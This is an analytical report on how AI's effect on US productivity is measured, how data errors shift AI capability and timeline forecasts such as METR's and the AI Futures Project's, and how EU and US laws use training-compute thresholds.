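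Bick and his co-authors used a standard economic model to convert the 1.4% time saving in 2024 into a productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same ratio, the gain in 2026 would be about 1.7%. They also calculated that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, and noted that randomised experiments had found similar gains. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 33% depends on the share of work hours in which people used AI. They could only narrow that share to between 1.3% and 5.4%, and they used the middle of the range. The hourly gain would be 85% at the bottom of the range and 20% at the top, so a wide range of experimental results would have seemed to agree.

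The order of the questions also matters. The St. Louis Fed later changed the order and revised the 2024 results. The original data put weekly use at work at about 22% of workers in late 2024, but the current series puts it at 28.2% for the third quarter of that year. Comparing the original 2024 figure with the 2026 one would make growth in use look one and a half times as large as it does in the revised series.

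Time saved doesn't always lead to more output. An employee who finishes early may take a longer break without telling anyone, which leaves productivity unchanged.

### What the executives reported

Managers report much smaller gains than workers do. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms use AI. Of the executives, 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years.

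News coverage made this sound like a finding about firms that use AI. TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?* claimed in its headline that many firms "see no obvious benefit despite billions in investment". But the 89% includes firms that didn't use AI, and the three years include time before many of the others started using it. If every firm that reported an effect used AI, about 16% of the firms using AI reported one. That is still a small minority, so the survey gives some reason to doubt that gains have been large so far. It doesn't show that AI had no effect on average or that it can't have one.

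The average answer was a gain of 0.29%. Executives could choose between no impact, a change of less than 5% and a change of more than 5%, in either direction. The researchers counted small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%. This makes the average quite sensitive to gains too small for an executive to notice. If the firms that answered "no impact" had each gained 0.3%, the average would nearly double.

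For the next three years, the same executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4%, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. About 25% of all respondents expected a small gain and 12% a large one. Counting a large gain as 15% instead of 7.5% would raise the overall forecast above 2%. The researchers point out that these executives have predicted their firms' sales and employment well. However, executives can check a sales forecast against actual sales every year, while they never find out what their sales would have been without AI.

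Workers said they were saving 2.2% of all work hours, while American, British and German executives put the productivity gain at 0.24% to 0.29%. Workers may overestimate their savings or keep the time for themselves, and managers may overlook small gains spread across many jobs. Firms may also need to reorganise before the time saved increases sales. Rinehart (2026) stressed in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that gains on tasks do not automatically produce measurable gains for firms.

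### Output divided by hours

Labour productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output rose by 2.5% and hours by 0.2%. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, rather than the published 2.2, because of rounding.

If the hours count is 1% too high, measured productivity is about 1% too low. The count comes largely from a monthly survey of employers, which the government later corrects using fuller tax records. The cut in hours that raised the growth figure for the third quarter of 2025 was part of a correction reaching back to the second quarter of 2024. When it made this correction in March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average productivity growth since the end of 2019, when the current business cycle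 began, from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the difference adds up to about 1%.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, suggested in July 2026 that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019 (reported in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). The correction to the hours count was about twice as large as this estimate.

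Figures for single quarters are noisier still. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, reports productivity growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026. By November the figure seems to have been 2.1%, according to a market post on 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau lowered its first-quarter productivity figure after growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, was revised from 2.0% to 1.6%.

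| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9%, later 5.2% | 1.9% (first figure) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4%, later 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The fourth-quarter figures come from the official release as reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

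Productivity growth over a full year is much steadier than the quarterly rates, which are annualized and so magnify each quarter's change about fourfold. AI's effect would still be hard to see in the yearly figures. Workers reported that AI saved them 1.6% of their hours in late 2024 and 2.2% by mid-2026. Taken at face value, that increase would add about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth, but the yearly figures in the table vary by twice that much.

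Small errors in measured productivity growth can substantially change deficit forecasts. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, began to assume that AI would raise productivity. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the office's estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. If a forecaster assumed that the latest revision of 0.2 points would last, the projected ten-year deficit would change by about $600 billion.

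### Gains and costs that output leaves out

US national accounts have no line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates AI's effects indirectly, from data on whole industries.

One difficulty is accounting for changes in quality. To measure output, statisticians divide spending by prices. If a software company adds AI features and raises its price from $100 to $110, the increase should count as output to the extent that customers get a better product. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they record no growth even though the product improved. Software prices have risen, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) suggests that new AI features may be part of the reason.

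Free AI services can make output appear to fall. Someone who used to pay $200 for a translation and now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot is better off, but the $200 sale disappears from GDP. Output can also appear to rise when companies use AI to produce reports that nobody needed and bill for them.

Adopting AI can also lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern that economists call the J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. Five of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI, an investment that output figures leave out, so measured output drops to 95. The following year all 100 are back at their usual jobs and produce 5% more than before, or 105 units. Measured productivity rises by 10.5%, although AI made the firm only 5% more productive.

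Furman thinks that some firms are in this dip, most have not yet used AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to get large gains from it. If he is right, today's average is a poor guide to AI's eventual effect. But people can use the J-curve to explain any disappointing number, since a technology that never pays off looks the same in its early years.

### Data centres and imported chips

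AI can raise GDP without making any worker more productive, because companies spend so much on building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year, but estimates that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

Most of the difference comes from comparing the spending with its earlier trend and then subtracting imports. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its trend from 2015 to 2022. Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves

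1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%.

Statisticians add an imported chip to GDP as investment and subtract it as an import, so the two entries cancel. If they record the investment but miss the import, they overstate GDP by the price of the chip. Missing a tenth of these imports would overstate GDP by about 0.1%, a third of the building boom's estimated effect. The import share is also uncertain. If it were 90%, the direct contribution would be 0.13% instead of 0.3%, and Furman notes that trade data suggest the share could be higher than he assumed.

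Furman's full estimate comes from the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, which also accounts for the response of interest rates. Share prices have risen along with the building boom, and people with more valuable shares spend more. Including this effect, he estimates that GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. He warns that the estimate comes from only one model.

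Furman's 0.6% excludes any gains from people working better with AI, the signs of which he called "debatable and not large". His figures can still matter for interpreting the productivity statistics. When demand rises, firms often get more output from their existing staff before hiring, so AI spending could account for some of the recent growth in output per hour even if nobody used AI at work.

### Is AI already in the data?

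Several analysts think AI may already be raising national productivity. The economist Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains from individual studies had not reached the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026, citing the large upward revision to those figures. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, interprets several quarters of rising output and almost flat hours as an emerging structural shift, and lists early effects of AI among the possible causes. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed compare the present with the mid-1990s, when the internet was spreading but its benefits had not yet appeared in the data. Fortune (2026) reports that they think a boom might have begun that will "only become clear in retrospect".

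The revision is weak evidence that AI was the cause. It showed that Americans had worked fewer hours than the bureau thought, but not why, and a later revision could reverse it.

Philip Luck of CSIS argues instead that productivity growth rose because firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and then let their numbers shrink. Productivity growth went from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022 because hours grew more slowly, while output grew at about its old pace. The industries that had kept the most extra workers later cut hours the most, whereas none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

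Luck also cites a San Francisco Fed productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, which rose just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. These findings make AI an unlikely explanation for most of the acceleration since 2022. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Luck also describes hours as falling, but the official count rose 0.2% over the year to mid-2026.

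According to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, a St. Louis Fed analysis found that industries where workers reported saving one percentage point more time with AI had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their earlier trend. Saved time alone should not produce a gap that large, since saving 1% of hours should raise output per hour by about 1%. Industries that take up AI quickly probably differ in other ways. The correlation was only 0.32, so differences in time saved account for about a tenth of the variation in growth. The St. Louis Fed did not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

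Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call the effect on labour productivity uncertain.

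The official figures are good enough to rule out the most dramatic claims about AI's current effect on productivity. If AI had tripled output per hour in a tenth of all American work, productivity in the whole economy would have risen by 20%, which is more than it has grown from all causes since the end of 2019. Either very few people work three times as fast with AI, or most of the extra speed produces nothing their employers can sell.

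## How do errors in the data change growth rates and forecasts?

A constant error in the data usually shifts a forecast by months, while an error in the growth rate can shift it by years. The curve shape a forecaster assumes can shift it by decades, and more accurate data would do little to reduce that effect.

### Every value wrong by the same factor

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and every estimate of it is wrong by a factor of k. The estimated date at which it crosses a given level is then off by

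shift in years = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If every estimate is three times too high, the trend appears to reach any given level ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years too early, or about 8 months. A factor of 31, the limit of Epoch AI's least certain class, shifts the date by 2.1 years.

For time horizons, it is easier to count doublings. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it moves a forecast date by 23 months if horizons double every 7 months and by 13 months if they double every 4. The same error therefore moves the date less when growth is faster.

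*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) extrapolates from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model to a horizon of one working month (167 hours). That takes about 8 doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed, which adds 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the forecast date would be 4.8 years later.

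### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the growth rate causes a larger error in the forecast the further ahead the forecast extends. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute is 4-fold to 6-fold a year. Forecasts based on the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 5, after four years, even if today's value is exactly right.

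Errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the level when the target is distant, but may not when it is nearer. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 and the doubling time by less than 10%. With a 7-month doubling time, the error in horizons moves the forecast date by about 8 months. The error in doubling time moves it by less than 6 months if the target is 8 doublings away, and becomes the larger of the two only after about 12 doublings.

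Random error in the plotted values makes the growth rate less certain without pushing it up or down. For a straight line fitted to logarithms,

standard error of the slope = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. Suppose 30 models are spread evenly over five years and s is 0.6 in base-10 logarithms, so that a typical model is a factor of 4 from the line. The sum is about 67, which gives a standard error of 0.073 orders of magnitude a year. If the fitted growth is fivefold a year, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5-fold to 7-fold.

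Better compute estimates would narrow this interval only slightly, because models released at the same time really do differ in size. If 90% of the estimates are within a factor of 3, their errors have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Removing the errors entirely would reduce s from 0.6 to 0.52, and the interval would still run from about 3.7 to 6.7.

A longer record helps more, since spreading the same 30 models over ten years would halve the standard error. When METR's researchers used only models from 2024, horizons seemed to double every three months, a result they considered too fragile to extrapolate. They wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The longer record gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. But fitting a single straight line to six years of data means assuming that growth was steady throughout.

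### Drift and record-holders

An error that changes over time biases the estimated growth rate. If estimates start out accurate but are twice too high five years later, true growth of 5-fold a year appears as 5 × 2<sup>1/5</sup>, or 5.7-fold. Leaving out post-training makes growth look slower. If the omitted part grew from almost nothing to half the total over five years, true growth of 5.7-fold a year would appear as 5-fold.

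When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long the tasks would take people, models' time horizons appeared to double about every 70 days. METR's own tasks gave 104 days for models from the same year. Doubling every 70 days is 37-fold growth per year, compared with 11-fold for 104 days. The annotators had underestimated the easiest tasks the most. Weak models succeed mainly on easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short and the later growth looked too fast.

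Charts that show only record-holders are biased upwards, because overestimated models are more likely to appear to set records. Suppose ten models each used exactly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. The highest estimate will be about 0.46 too high on average, so the apparent record will be about 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the errors stay the same size every year, the trend line will be too high but its slope will be correct. If developers disclose less over time and the errors double in size over five years, the apparent record will end up at 8.4 times the true value, and 5-fold annual growth will appear as 6.2-fold. The bias is smaller when models differ greatly in true size, because the largest model then usually has the highest estimate too.

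A new record can also mislead a forecaster who uses it as a starting point. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. That estimate could be partly luck. But even starting from 5.3 hours in February, the bottom of METR's interval, horizons would reach about 30 hours by December if they doubled every 131 days, compared with 15 if they doubled every 7 months. Her forecast depended on the growth rate at least as much as on the noisy record.

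### Separating algorithms from compute

AI models improve because developers use more compute and because they find algorithms that make better use of it. Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. One way to estimate it is to fit

capability = a × log<sub>10</sub> C + b × t + constant

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. Here a is the gain from ten times as much compute, and b is the yearly gain at constant compute. The compute needed for a given capability then falls by a factor of 10<sup>b/a</sup> each year.

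Random errors in C do more than widen the interval. On a chart of capability against compute, the models furthest to the right include some whose compute was overestimated. They are less capable than their position would suggest, and the reverse is true on the left, so the fitted line is too flat. The share of a that survives is

σ² / (σ² + e²)

where σ is the true spread of log<sub>10</sub> C among models released at the same time and e is the standard deviation of the errors. With σ = 1.0 and e = 0.5, the share is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. Adding more models with the same errors does not bring it closer to 100%.

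The regression attributes most of the missing part of compute's effect to time, because compute and release dates rise together. Suppose the true values are a = 10 points per order of magnitude of compute and b = 7 points per year, and compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year. Capability then rises by 14 points a year, half from compute and half from algorithms. If noisy data reduce the estimate of a to 8, the estimate of b rises to 14 − 8 × 0.7 = 8.4 to match the same total. True algorithmic progress is 10<sup>7/10</sup>, or 5-fold a year, but the regression gives 10<sup>8.4/8</sup>, or 11-fold, because b is too high and a is too low.

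Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, or 2.83-fold progress a year. Random errors in the compute data would tend to push such an estimate up. Separately, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the gain, because some innovations save more compute at larger scales.

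The two explanations fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts. The paper puts the growth of compute at 4.1-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency depended only on compute, each tenfold increase in compute would have made algorithms about 5.5 times as efficient. If compute growth then slowed to 2-fold a year, algorithmic progress would slow to 1.7-fold, whereas progress that depended only on time would continue at 2.83-fold. Even perfect compute data would not show which explanation is right if compute always rose with time. Researchers would need models of very different sizes from the same period.

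*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) partly avoids this problem by measuring the effect of compute within two families of open models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. It then uses

ln A = (ln Y) / ε − ln C

where A, Y and C are the annual growth factors of algorithmic efficiency, time horizon and compute. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. The result is algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, including post-training, which the paper considers close to the 2024 estimate.

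The weakness is ε, which was estimated from two model families that may not represent the rest. If horizons grow 3.3-fold a year, compute grows 4-fold and ε is 0.45, algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year. If ε were 20% lower, at 0.36, algorithmic progress would be about 7-fold a year.

Epoch AI checked its own estimates more directly by finding models that matched an earlier capability with less compute than any previous model. But this again selects record-holders, so it is especially likely to pick models whose compute was underestimated. Another check compares models whose compute is within a factor of √2 of a reference value, but even the best class of compute estimates can be off by a factor of 3, which can easily put a model in the wrong group.

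METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes algorithmic efficiency was growing 5-fold a year in January 2026, and calls estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain". Over three years, efficiency would grow 23-fold at a rate of 2.83-fold a year, 43-fold at 3.5-fold a year, and 125-fold at 5-fold a year.

### Benchmark scores used twice

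Regressions that separate the effects of compute and algorithms on benchmark scores must exclude compute estimates derived from those scores. Suppose ten times as much compute normally adds 10 points to a score, and a developer gains 10 points through a better algorithm without using more compute. An analyst who infers compute from the score will conclude that the model used ten times as much. In a regression that includes this estimate, all 10 points will seem to come from compute and none from algorithms.

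Errors from inferring a model's compute from its test score hide algorithmic progress, while random errors in compute exaggerate it. For DeepSeek-V2, the inferred compute was 4.6 times the actual amount. Inferred values also lie on or near the curve used to infer them, so they make the relationship between compute and capability look more certain than it is.

Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that researchers can filter these entries out. Filtering removes the circularity but also excludes many of the secretive developers' models, which may have no other estimate.

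### From three inputs to May 2028

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain their August forecast using a simple model with three inputs.

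The first is uplift (u), the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today. The second is the time (d) in which the excess, u − 1, doubles. The third is the uplift (U) that corresponds to an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 5 months and 20, so the waiting time is

d × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1) / (u − 1)) = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 / 1) = 21 months.

Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. The other dates in the table come from changing one input at a time.

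| Input | Basis for the value | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| All three as above | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift today 1.2 | METR's second trial, higher result | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | METR's second trial, lower result | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | Staff surveys, adjusted | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed 32 | Median from the group's full model | September 2028 |

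The two METR results look almost the same, but they produce dates nearly a year apart because the formula uses only the excess over 1, which is 0.04 for one and 0.2 for the other. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because METR thought its trial understated the benefit of AI.

The doubling time is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling time of about 2 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

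The forecasters think the employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this matters little for the doubling time unless the bias has grown. They are right if employees exaggerate the excess by a constant factor. But if the first estimate was accurate and the later uplift was actually 2, not 4, the excess only quadrupled, and the unadjusted doubling time was 3.5 months instead of 2.

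Their full model has many more inputs, and the three forecasters reached very different dates from largely the same evidence. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

### A dispute about the curve

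The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons instead of uplift, and it allowed each doubling of the horizon to be easier or harder than the last. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa objected that this one setting could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the setting.

The setting strongly affects the forecast, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and AI needs ten doublings to reach some target.

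| Length of each doubling | Time to reach the target | Extra time if the target is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 26 months | 4 months |
| Same as the last | 40 months | 13 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 64 months | 39 months |

In the first row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, which would make the time horizon infinite. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the long-run trend must have been faster than exponential. This argument doesn't establish when growth will become faster than exponential, or whether it already has.

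Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons and does not assume that they grow faster than exponentially. It predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in late 2032. Kwa calls its inputs educated guesses. For example, he assumes that raising automation from 50% to 73% of tasks would need between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which combines compute with algorithmic efficiency. That would take 7 to 20 months at his starting growth rates, which together increase effective compute roughly 13-fold a year. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

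The AI Futures Project accepted much of this criticism. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, which they called a huge weakness of the time-horizon method, and that disagreements about the trend's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer uplift, and were encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, time horizon and revenue gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

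### How the date moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. His forecasts for the Automated Coder then moved earlier.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
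|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, in the April revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon required for an Automated Coder from 3 years to 1. If ten doublings had remained under the original estimates, they would have taken 55 months. The shorter doubling time would save 15 months, and the lower requirement would remove 1.6 doublings, saving about 6 more. Part of the change in doubling time came from METR's switch to a new set of tasks, so a revision to the measurements helped to move the forecast.

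In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure later raised to 75%. The result depends on how they average. Aggregating by category gave 58% to 66%, and averaging individual predictions gave 75% to 84%. Developments that take two years in the scenario would take 41 months at 58% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

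The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the growth rate rose from about 15 points a year to 29, or 1.9 times the old rate. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

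Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. That matches the calculation 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In August, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers.

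This estimate is uncertain because METR had only about a year of data for the faster trend. If a 5-point error in the latest scores reduced the new slope from 29 points a year to 24, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and a ratio of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. With the same 80% share, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no effect. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

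Lifland and colleagues also reran their old model, keeping only simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Such futures were very unlikely under the model, so this date comes from its least typical simulations. Either the model was wrong or the speed-up estimate was too high, and we can't tell which from the rerun. The forecasters examined several ways the model could have been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some of these methods do not assume further acceleration, but the one that extends the recent rate of progress still depends on that rate being right.

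### What better data could settle

Better measurements of uplift would narrow the range of forecast dates considerably. In the three-input model, uplift values from 1.04 to 4 produce dates that span 31 months. If repeated trials narrowed the range to 1.8–2.2, the dates would span only 3 months. Kwa suggests running such trials over several years, and giving older models the tasks people now give newer ones. The second method could show how quickly AI is taking over real work without relying on people's memories of how useful older models were.

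Fuller disclosure of training compute would correct the levels on a chart and reduce the errors that exaggerate algorithmic progress, but it would not show what shape the curve will take in the future. In the example where the doubling time changes, the first two doublings take 7.6 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 8 months if all are equal and 8.4 months if each is 10% longer. These differences of about 12 days are far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's doubling time, yet the three curves reach the target between 26 and 64 months from now.

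The past is also an imperfect guide to the shape. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch below 30 minutes, so the difficulty of a doubling has already varied within the range that METR measured.

More years of data would eventually separate the curves, but a forecaster could become less certain in the meantime. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year should, on average, narrow the range of dates for the Automated Coder, but could easily widen it. The range could widen because evidence of slower progress would shift more probability to later years, when the group expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

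## Can a law rest on a compute threshold that is hard to measure?

A law can use a compute threshold to choose which AI models need closer attention, because developers can usually estimate their own training compute well enough. Outsiders often can't, and for a model near the threshold their estimate may be little better than a guess. The bigger weakness is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, so even if compute were measured perfectly, the threshold would slowly stop identifying the models legislators intended to cover.

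### The lines and their legal status

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That status brings lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

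These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither European threshold decides a model's classification on its own. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A provider whose model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

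American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses that figure, as does New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027. Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. The main proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10✖26 integer or floating-point operations". Read literally, that is 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant 10<sup>26</sup>. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

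The FRONTIER Act adds tests of company size that are much easier to check. Only a "large" frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. To count as large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it as one of three serious federal bills. The others are the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A separate Anthropic draft, which leaked in October, would have overridden SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

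| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | In use, not binding |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10<sup>26</sup> | Bill, since revised |
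| Anthropic's draft | 10<sup>25</sup> | Leaked draft, not introduced |

### What Europe counts as training

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so a single model can have two correct figures. For the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, they count the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

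The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation). It can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

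These choices can decide whether a model falls above or below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Two trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text, the best tenth of 20 trillion tokens generated by a model with 200 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, since it needs no backward pass. The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

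| What the total includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Also writing the text it kept | 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Also writing the text it discarded | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Also training the larger model | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

The third row follows the Commission's rule. If the developer published all the synthetic text, the first row would apply instead, and the same model would fall below the threshold. The Commission makes this exception because providers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That reason is fair for text they found on the web but less so for text they generated themselves. The definition in the FRONTIER Act does not mention synthetic data, so an American regulator might well use the first row too.

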